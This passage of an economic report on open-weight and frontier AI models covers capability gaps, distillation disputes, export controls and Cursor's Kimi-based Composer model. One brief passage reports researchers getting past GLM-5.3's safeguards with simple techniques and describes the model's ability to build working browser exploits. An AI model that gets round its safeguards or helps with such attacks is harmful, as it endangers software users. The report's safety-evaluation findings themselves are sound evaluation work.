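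In their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

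Small differences in reliability can become large over many steps. If one model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, and neither can recover from a mistake, the first will complete a 32-step task about 52 per cent of the time and the second about 19 per cent. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so this overstates the gap, but it suggests why an open model can nearly match a frontier model in short tests and still disappoint a customer who wants it to work alone for a day. The difference would matter much less for the dentists' assistant, whose tasks take four or five steps.

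### What could widen the gap

The cost of training frontier models is rising about 2.4-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Chinese developers have much less money and computing power than American ones. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, compared with Anthropic's $4.6 billion, although Z.ai can also raise money from investors, who valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

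Grogan nevertheless argues that expensive training no longer protects frontier developers, and that open models had already reached frontier performance by March 2026. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model, not the experiments that led to it. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's next major model, weeks after Grogan wrote, also don't support his claim that open models had reached the frontier. He has a stronger case that followers can reach a given level of performance cheaply once someone else has shown it is possible.

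AI may also be speeding up research inside the leading laboratories. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published in November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

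Suppose open models start six months behind closed ones and keep improving at the old pace, while closed models begin to improve twice as fast. After a year, closed models will have made two years' progress at the old pace and open models one year's. Open models will then match the closed models of nine months earlier, so the lag will have grown by half, while the gap in ability will have tripled.

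The measurements show no such widening yet, and open developers can share in the speed-up by using AI in their own research and learning from the faster models' outputs.

### What narrows it

Open developers publish many of their methods. DeepSeek described a model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text, which greatly reduces computing. Moonshot published a technique that lets later parts of a model draw directly on the outputs of earlier parts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model with this technique matched a standard one with 20 per cent less training computation. Closed developers can read these papers too, so publication helps followers most when it saves them from repeating one another's experiments.

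Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with less than a tenth of the training computation, by Epoch's estimates. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, five months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative.

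Distillation is the more contentious explanation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

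In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported, after a seven-month investigation, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect those models' outputs.

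Some of these accusations rest on account records, which are fairly direct evidence that somebody collected outputs on a large scale. Others rest on resemblance between two models, which is weaker evidence because the internet is full of text from ChatGPT and Claude, and any model trained on web pages will pick up some of it. Neither kind of evidence shows how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, and an entrant would need to know that to guess what will happen if American companies manage to stop it.

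Distillation also has limits. A company can't distil a model that it can't use, and a model trained on another's answers may learn little about tasks that the other refuses. The second limit might explain why Kimi K3 did badly at writing attack software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause.

A cautious developer that restricts its best model also makes it harder to copy, but perhaps not for long. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. By August, Z.ai had GLM-5.3, which can do the same. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous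 cyber capabilities.

### Companies can stop publishing

Every open-weight model named in the table is Chinese. No law requires their makers to release the weights of future models, and other companies have changed course. Meta led the field with its open Llama models from 2023, but Epoch lists its 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

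Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. But Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. The better open models become at hacking, the stronger the case for governments to restrict them, so the supply of an entrant's best components may also be the least secure.

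Financial pressure could also end the releases. The House committees describe Chinese developers as running heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidised computing power, and believe the companies have begun to look for profits. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A developer can't realistically withdraw an MIT licence from a model that people have already downloaded, but it can attach stricter terms to the next version.

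### Beijing and Washington

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's October article *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes exemptions that are important for entrants. The controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and exports of open-source technology would go through a simplified licensing procedure. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

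Weights that are already public would therefore stay public. But officials could still refuse a simplified licence for a model they considered too valuable or too dangerous. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The rules have not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the draft appeared. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limits on foreign access to its most advanced models.

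American policy could also cut off entrants' supply of Chinese models. The committees compare these models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They think models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and punishing illicit extraction.

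In July, nearly 200 American startups asked the Trump administration for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reports that the signatories, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories had an interest in exaggerating the damage, but their letters are good evidence that many entrants now depend on Chinese models and don't think they could easily replace them.

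Access to closed models can also be interrupted. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models until the end of June 2026, and some experts believe this increased demand for GLM-5.2, according to AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

### American and European alternatives

The strongest recent American release is probably Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines. Tunguz (2026) reports that it has 975 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 experiment, it solved fewer programming tasks than GLM-5.3, whichever scaffold it used. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but it scored 141 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6 had reached 152 by April 2026. Google's Gemma 4 is much smaller, with 31 billion parameters, and comes with restrictions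 on use.

Europe's main supplier is the French company Mistral, which released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache licence in December 2025. None of the open models that CAISI, AISI or Epoch singled out as the best of 2026 is European or American. The House committees also found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance that businesses want.

### What an entrant can count on

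An entrant can count on keeping any open-weight model it has already downloaded. In December 2026, that means a model about as good for general work as the best closed models were four to eight months earlier. For long, unsupervised tasks, the entrant should plan on a gap closer to eight months.

The most capable open models are the hardest to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would fit on three. Most small companies would probably choose the smaller model or pay another company to run the larger one.

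Open models are not always cheaper than closed ones. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. An entrant's customers may also object to a Chinese model, whatever its price. AsiaOne reports that concerns about data security have limited its use in regulated industries such as banking.

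New releases at the present level seem likely to continue for some months, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after the draft controls. Over a year or more, an entrant's access to new models depends on decisions by the Chinese and US governments and a handful of Chinese companies. If releases stopped today with open models six months behind, the lag would reach eighteen months by December 2027, except for any improvement the entrant could make through further training.

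That would barely affect the dentists' assistant. A company that sells coding agents would be in trouble much sooner, since programmers switch quickly to better models, as Anthropic's sales show. The company could use Inkling or its successors, or rent a closed model from the frontier developer it was trying to displace.

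## Have companies built on open models taken customers from frontier developers?

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, is the best-known company to compete with frontier developers while depending on their models. It grew quickly by combining an open-source editor with models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic then overtook it with a rival product, and Cursor responded by building its own model from a Chinese open-weight one. SpaceX bought Cursor five months later.

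### An open-source editor and rented models

Four friends from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere in 2022. They first worked on models to help mechanical engineers design parts, but they had no experience in the field and soon gave it up. In March 2023 they released Cursor, an improved version of Microsoft's open-source code editor, VS Code, that used large models developed by others. Cursor predicted how a programmer would finish a line and could suggest changes elsewhere in the file.

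In *Cursor's crossroads*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that Cursor's annualised revenue (roughly, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $500 million in May 2025 to $1 billion in October and more than $2 billion in February 2026. It had been about $100 million at the start of 2025.

Much of this money went to Anthropic. Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer in early 2025, according to QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article. An unnamed employee claimed that Cursor had once supplied 40 to 50 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Bao Yilong (2026) repeats the claim in a history of Cursor for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

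That share looks too high. Sacra's *Claude Code vs. Cursor* puts Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2025 at about $1.1 billion from metered use and $300 million from subscriptions. If Cursor had paid Anthropic all of its $100 million in revenue, it would have supplied about 7 per cent of that total. Cursor's revenue in the year to January 2026 was about $770 million, and Anthropic's in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so the same calculation gives 17 per cent. Cursor could have spent more than its revenue by using investors' money, but it also bought models from OpenAI. The employee may have meant a brief period or only one part of Anthropic's business.

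### Anthropic becomes a competitor

In early 2025, Anthropic called Cursor to show it a new product, Claude Code. It had a plain text interface and let programmers hand whole tasks to agents, whereas Cursor's editor was for people who wrote code alongside a model. According to Bao, Anthropic's executives had privately assured Cursor's executives that Claude Code was mainly a research project.

Programmers adopted Claude Code slowly at first, then rapidly after Anthropic released better models in May 2025. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion within six months and $2.5 billion by February 2026, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Over the New Year holiday, Cursor's employees tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and realised that programmers no longer needed to check every line the model wrote. On 5 January, Cursor's leaders held a meeting titled "War Time" and made building the best coding model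 the company's first priority.

Claude Code seems to have overtaken Cursor mostly by growing faster in an expanding market, though some customers did switch. In February, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage-servicing startup, cancelled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code. But Cursor's revenue had just doubled in three months, and a person familiar with the business told Forbes that Cursor had only ever lost one or two large corporate customers. Six developers and founders told Garfinkle that they used several coding tools at once.

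Cost was a harder problem. Cursor paid close to retail prices for models that Anthropic could run at cost. In 2025, Cursor estimated that a Claude Code subscriber paying $200 a month could use up to $2,000 worth of computing, and someone else later estimated $5,000. These are maximums, and The Decoder points out that outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models. Still, one of Cursor's backers told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business", and Cursor was losing money on individual subscribers, though not on corporate customers.

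Cursor also had reason to fear for its supply. Anthropic had cut off another coding startup, Windsurf, while Windsurf was negotiating its own sale.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor began training its own models, called Composer, in 2025. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the version the company released in March 2026.

They first tested several candidate base models on their knowledge of programming and their ability to predict Cursor's own code and track a program's changing state. After also considering how efficiently each model would run, they chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Tunguz notes that Kimi K2.5 was about eight weeks old, while OpenAI's open-weight model was about eight months old.

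The second step was continued pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, and Cursor continued this process on a large dataset, mostly code. The model trained mainly on passages of 32,000 tokens, then on passages of up to 256,000 so that it could handle large projects, and finally, for a short time, on selected coding tasks.

To check whether the extra training helped, the researchers gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version. The better a version predicted code before the reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards.

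The third step was large-scale reinforcement learning. The system put a software project in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had the model attempt a task several times. An attempt scored higher if the code worked, was concise and followed good engineering practice. The model never saw the same task twice, and the tasks got harder as training went on.

Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for effort:

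penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The technical report doesn't give their values, but if k is 1 and q is 0.5, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Raising x from 0 to 3 then adds 2 points to the penalty, and so does raising it from 15 to 24. The same extra effort therefore adds much more to the penalty on a simple request than on a task that already needs hundreds of steps.

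When a task was too long to process at once, the model summarized its progress and continued from the summary. The final score also applied to the summaries, so the model learned which details to keep. The researchers also had to correct bad habits, such as when the model started writing long passages of reasoning in its code comments at times.

Cursor did all of this inside its own scaffold, running a copy of its production system so that the model could train with the tools Cursor's customers use. The scaffold experiments suggested that a model trained in one scaffold may do worse in another, but this matters little to a company that sells its model and scaffold together.

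Cursor had started with other companies' parts, but by this stage it was training models on a large scale, which cost far more than writing a scaffold. It ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each of several clusters, and the main training job used specialised chips in three regions. The company had raised $3.3 billion in 2025. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model came from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). If he is right, and Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 is too, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to roughly a third of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5.

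### The missing name

Cursor announced Composer 2 on 19 March without mentioning Kimi. VentureBeat reported that, within hours, a developer called Fynn had intercepted requests from Cursor's program and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post about it received 2.6 million views. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been "a miss".

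In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for others. The technical report, released later, names Kimi K2.5 as the base. Forbes had reported two weeks before the launch that Cursor built its Composer models on Chinese open-weight models.

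The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) suggests that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that it couldn't build a frontier model from scratch. This is a guess about motive, but a plausible one for a company that was raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion. The episode also shows how hard it is to measure the use of open models. If Fynn hadn't looked, customers might have thought Composer 2 was an entirely American product, and surveys of which models companies use would have missed the open model behind it.

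### Scores and prices

The table gives the scores in the technical report. Cursor ran most of the tests in its own scaffold. Where a model's developer had published a different score, the developer's figure is in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
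| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 did best on CursorBench, which Cursor's engineers assembled from their own work. Its tasks resemble customers' requests, which are short and vague, and require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. But Cursor also designed the model's training to imitate such sessions, so the test favours Composer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers faults in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored less than one point above Moonshot's published result for Kimi K2.5. It gained 11 to 14 points on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, so the extra training clearly helped there.

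Safety filters made a small difference to the comparison. OpenAI's refused five of the Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted these as failures.

Composer 2's price was its stronger selling point. The model cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of Anthropic's price for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15. But Cursor set a faster version as the default, at three times Composer 2's basic price. For a job with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, the faster version would cost about $1.88, GPT-5.4 $3.25 and Opus 4.6 $6.25, if all three needed the same number of tokens.

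Better evidence came in May with Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same Kimi model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's scaffold on the Coding Agent Index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. It trailed Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex (65), both at their highest settings. Composer 2.5 cost an average of $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

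A company that didn't train its own base model came within a few points of the best coding products at about a tenth of the cost. That comparison is out of date because frontier developers have since released much stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company still building on Kimi K2.5 would need to repeat the process with a newer base model to keep up.

### The sale to SpaceX

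Cursor decided to stop depending on other companies' base models. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models. Cursor would train on SpaceX's computers, and SpaceX gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion and would pay $10 billion if it didn't. According to Bao, the $10 billion would have been $1.5 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in free computing. Cursor also began to train new models from scratch.

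SpaceX completed the purchase in August for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX Has Officially Acquired AI Coding Startup Cursor*). In its announcement, Cursor (2026) emphasised access to what it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world and described Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

In April, two House committees began investigating Anysphere and Airbnb over their use of Chinese models. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it has made no decision and set no timetable. Anysphere can now consider Grok as a replacement, which it couldn't have done as an independent company without renting from a competitor.

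Cursor at first brought Anthropic business by selling Claude to programmers who might not have bought it directly, but it later took some business away. Whenever a Cursor user chose Composer instead of Claude, Anthropic lost a sale, even if the user also had a Claude Code subscription. By March 2026, Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model on Cursor. Nobody has published an estimate of how much revenue Anthropic lost this way, but its total revenue still grew very quickly.

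Cursor is good evidence that a company can combine existing parts into a product many people will pay for, and that further training can bring an open-weight model close to the frontier in one field. It is weaker evidence that such a company can stay independent. Anthropic responded with its own product, and Cursor decided it needed a frontier developer's computing power. A frontier developer now owns Cursor, so Cursor competes with Anthropic as part of another large laboratory.

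Anthropic's caution doesn't seem to have contributed much to Cursor's growth. None of these accounts attributes that growth to a model that Anthropic delayed or withheld. In 2025 Anthropic even gave Cursor early access to new models and used Cursor's feedback to improve them.

### Tokens and money

Cursor is one unusually successful company. The most commonly cited evidence about the wider market comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to models from many companies. ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press article from July, reports that the five most popular models on OpenRouter over the previous month were all Chinese. By mid-October, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly usage for 24 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026).

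These figures count tokens, and because open models are much cheaper, their share of spending is smaller. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied this difference in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites their study and one by Demirer and colleagues for the finding that open-weight models cost 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of equal capability.

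Suppose open models process 60 of every 100 tokens on a platform and cost 80 per cent less per token than closed ones. If a token costs 1 unit on a closed model, customers spend 12 units on open models (60 × 0.2) and 40 on closed ones. Open models then have 60 per cent of the usage but about 23 per cent of the spending (12 ÷ 52). Their share of spending would be about 13 per cent with a 90 per cent discount and about 31 per cent with a 70 per cent discount.

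The real price difference could be larger, because buyers of closed models often choose the most expensive ones. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) gives the House committees' price ranges as $1.15 to $4.95 per million tokens for Chinese open-weight models and $30 to $35 for Western alternatives. Those ranges probably compare cheap models with the best available rather than with models of similar quality.

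OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. Its users want to switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than most customers do. It leaves out Claude Code subscribers and the large companies that buy from Anthropic directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and these customers together supply most of Anthropic's revenue. It also leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own or rented machines. Token counts are an uneven measure of work too, since Kimi K3 tends to use many more tokens than its competitors on similar tasks.

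Download counts have similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' finding that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models. The figure covers only open models, and one download can lead to heavy use or none.

Evidence of switching is mostly anecdotal. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that he had moved many everyday tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release and found it "snappier" than Claude Fable. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to save money. Curt Meinhold, who founded a small company in North Carolina, thought that more than 90 per cent of users didn't need Anthropic's best models. Reporters look for people who have switched, so we can't use these examples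 to estimate how common switching is.

### Customers who assemble their own

A frontier developer can also lose business to its customers. Documents that the House committees collected from Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash give a rare look at how large companies use open models.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. They pay the companies that supply the machines, so a frontier developer may lose a sale without any other developer gaining one.

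It is not clear how many sales frontier developers have lost to companies built on open models. Airbnb says its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Cheap models also make new uses worthwhile. Without a cheap model, Airbnb might have paid for Claude to summarise a quarter of a million cases a day, or it might have decided that most of them didn't need a summary. Usage figures don't show how much of the open models' business was taken from frontier developers and how much exists only because the models are cheap.

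DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. Both entrants and frontier developers can win or lose this second kind of business quickly.

### A company that rents out open models

Fireworks AI, which gave Cursor access to Kimi K2.5, runs open-weight models for other businesses for a fee. It also ran the model for Cursor during reinforcement learning, generating the attempts that the training system then scored. Cynthia Zhang, a founding partner of the venture capital firm FutureX Capital, told Yicai that Fireworks had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue by October 2026.

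If that figure is right, Fireworks earns about as much as Cursor did a year earlier, without a famous product. It can offer customers whichever open model is best at the time, so its business doesn't depend on one model staying competitive. It also doesn't rent its models from a company that might cut off its access or undercut its prices. But it needs large amounts of computing power, and anyone with enough chips can run the same models.

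Fireworks' revenue is also small beside the frontier developers'. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, so Fireworks takes in roughly 1.5 per cent as much. Some of Fireworks' revenue would have gone to frontier developers if open models didn't exist, and each dollar may replace several dollars of closed-model sales because open models are much cheaper. At a discount of 80 per cent, $1 billion of open-model use would have cost $5 billion on equally capable closed models. Customers would surely have bought less at that price, so $5 billion is an upper limit on the lost sales at that discount.

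Zhang expects the revenue of closed models to fall as more application companies build on open ones. She names the legal AI company Harvey and the agent company Genspark, which are both developing their own models from Chinese open-weight ones. She also says that a leading American model is highly profitable for only about six months before prices start to fall, which is close to the usual lag between closed and open models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the quarter before she spoke, so the fall she expects hasn't started there. Open models may already be holding down its prices, but its revenue can still grow if customers use its models much more.

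Zhang invests in AI companies and has reason to be optimistic about open models. Fireworks is also more exposed than Cursor to restrictions on Chinese models. The House committees recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work, and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. If Congress or the administration also restricted their use in ordinary businesses, Cursor could turn to Grok, while Fireworks would have to persuade its customers to accept weaker American models.

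## Can frontier developers respond better than the firms that failed?

Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive response to the small copiers of the 1970s. Anthropic released Claude Code about two years after Cursor appeared, and a year later Claude Code was earning more than Cursor. One quick response doesn't show that frontier developers are safe from the older firms' fate, but we can compare their behaviour with each of the causes that scholars have proposed for those firms' failures.

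### Blindness to new arrangements

Kasper and GCA understood the parts of a chip-printing machine but misjudged how a rival had rearranged them, because their engineers relied on habits formed with an earlier design. Frontier developers routinely work on how components fit together. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own scaffolds and train their models to plan, call tools and check results inside them, so the people who build the models also have to know how those models work with the other components.

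Frontier developers have also had little time to form fixed habits. Henderson and Clark thought that firms stop noticing how components are arranged once an industry settles on a dominant design, and AI agents don't have one yet. Cursor says its product has moved from completing a few lines of code to building "AI teammates" that take on real work. When programmers began to delegate whole tasks, Cursor, rather than the frontier developers, had the outdated arrangement.

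Frontier developers may be more likely to overlook a change deeper in the product. Most language models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj consider whether the transformer is itself a dominant design. If it is, they expect a long period of steady improvement and then a plateau, when the design becomes a constraint. A laboratory that had organised itself around transformers might then be slow to adopt something else. That would help a company with a new kind of model, but not one that builds on today's open-weight models, which are mostly transformers too.

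### Fear of undercutting their own sales

Igami estimated that cannibalization explained more than half of the gap between established disk-drive makers and newcomers. Frontier developers have less to protect because customers soon abandon older models anyway, as Anthropic's reliance on its newest releases shows.

OpenAI has been willing to undercut itself on price. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that its GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. A customer who switched would have to buy nearly seven times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same amount. OpenAI presumably expected a competitor to make such an offer if it didn't, a motive Igami called pre-emption.

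Fear of cannibalization seems to affect what developers release openly. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored nine points below GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released the same month. Meta made its money from advertising and had few model sales to protect, so it could publish its Llama models. Even so, it kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed.

### The low end of the market

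The established firms Christensen studied left the bottom of the market to newcomers because the margins were poor and their best customers wanted better products. Frontier developers still compete in that part of the market. OpenAI sells small models such as GPT-5.4 mini, which was sometimes cheaper to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests.

Prices are also falling so fast that an entrant's cost advantage doesn't last long. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If an entrant's model matches a frontier model from six months ago, the cost of that performance has since fallen by a factor of about 3.6 (the square root of 13) at Epoch's rate. The entrant must charge less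 than 28 per cent of the frontier model's original price to beat the going rate. Epoch's estimate covers the whole market, including cheap open-weight models, so it doesn't show that frontier developers can match every price.

Some low-end customers want more than a low price. They may want to alter a model, run it on machines of their choice and keep using it for years. Airbnb alters Alibaba's Qwen models and runs them on machines of its choice. A frontier developer could compete for these customers only by publishing a good open-weight model of its own.

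### Rules of their own making

None of the industrial studies measured the cause that matters most for cautious developers, a firm's own safety rules. Henderson had data on research spending and sales, Igami on prices and adoption dates, and Sood and Tellis on performance, but none recorded whether a firm had held back a product it could have sold. We therefore can't tell from their results whether self-restraint makes an incumbent slightly or much more vulnerable. The nearest example is probably the postal services that lost out to email, but postal services don't usually choose their own restrictions.

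Unlike Kasper, which didn't see what it needed to build, a cautious developer may see the opening, have the right product and expect to profit from it, but still decline to sell because of its safety rules. Most work that companies do with open models, such as summarising support calls or booking dental appointments, poses no catastrophic risk, so a cautious developer can cut its prices there without breaking those rules. It can't respond so easily when an entrant offers a model with dangerous hacking skills or serves a use that the developer has refused.

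Rules are also easier to change than habits. Anthropic chose to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Kasper's engineers couldn't come to understand their gap mechanism just by deciding to. A cautious developer under pressure from entrants might therefore keep its customers and give up some of its caution. That would count as a successful response in the studies of older industries, which are based on lost sales and failed firms.

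### What a newcomer needs besides a model

An incumbent that responds late can still win if newcomers depend on things it controls. According to the economist David Teece's 1986 theory, the profits from an innovation depend on how easily others can copy it and on who owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to sell the innovation, such as factories, distribution, specialised skills and a trusted brand. They offer no protection if anyone can buy them, but if only a few firms have them, those firms can keep most of the profit even after the invention becomes common knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate although the patents on its formulation expired more than two decades ago.

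They applied the theory to AI. They thought that patents give little protection, and that secrecy works better but weakens as skilled engineers change jobs. They expected lasting protection to come from six complementary assets: computing power, the ability to run a model for large numbers of users, safety and governance procedures, influence over the tests used to compare models, private training data, and user feedback that improves the model. Because a few large firms would control these assets, those firms would dominate the market for models. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top of those models, as they do on smartphones.

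The third asset could make caution an advantage as well as a handicap. Safety work costs money and slows development, but a company that already does it may find it easier to satisfy regulators and win the public's trust. Azoulay and colleagues add that strict legal requirements could strengthen the leading firms, much as European privacy law was followed by greater concentration among web service providers. If they are right, some of what a cautious developer spends on safety also protects its business.

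### How the forecast has fared

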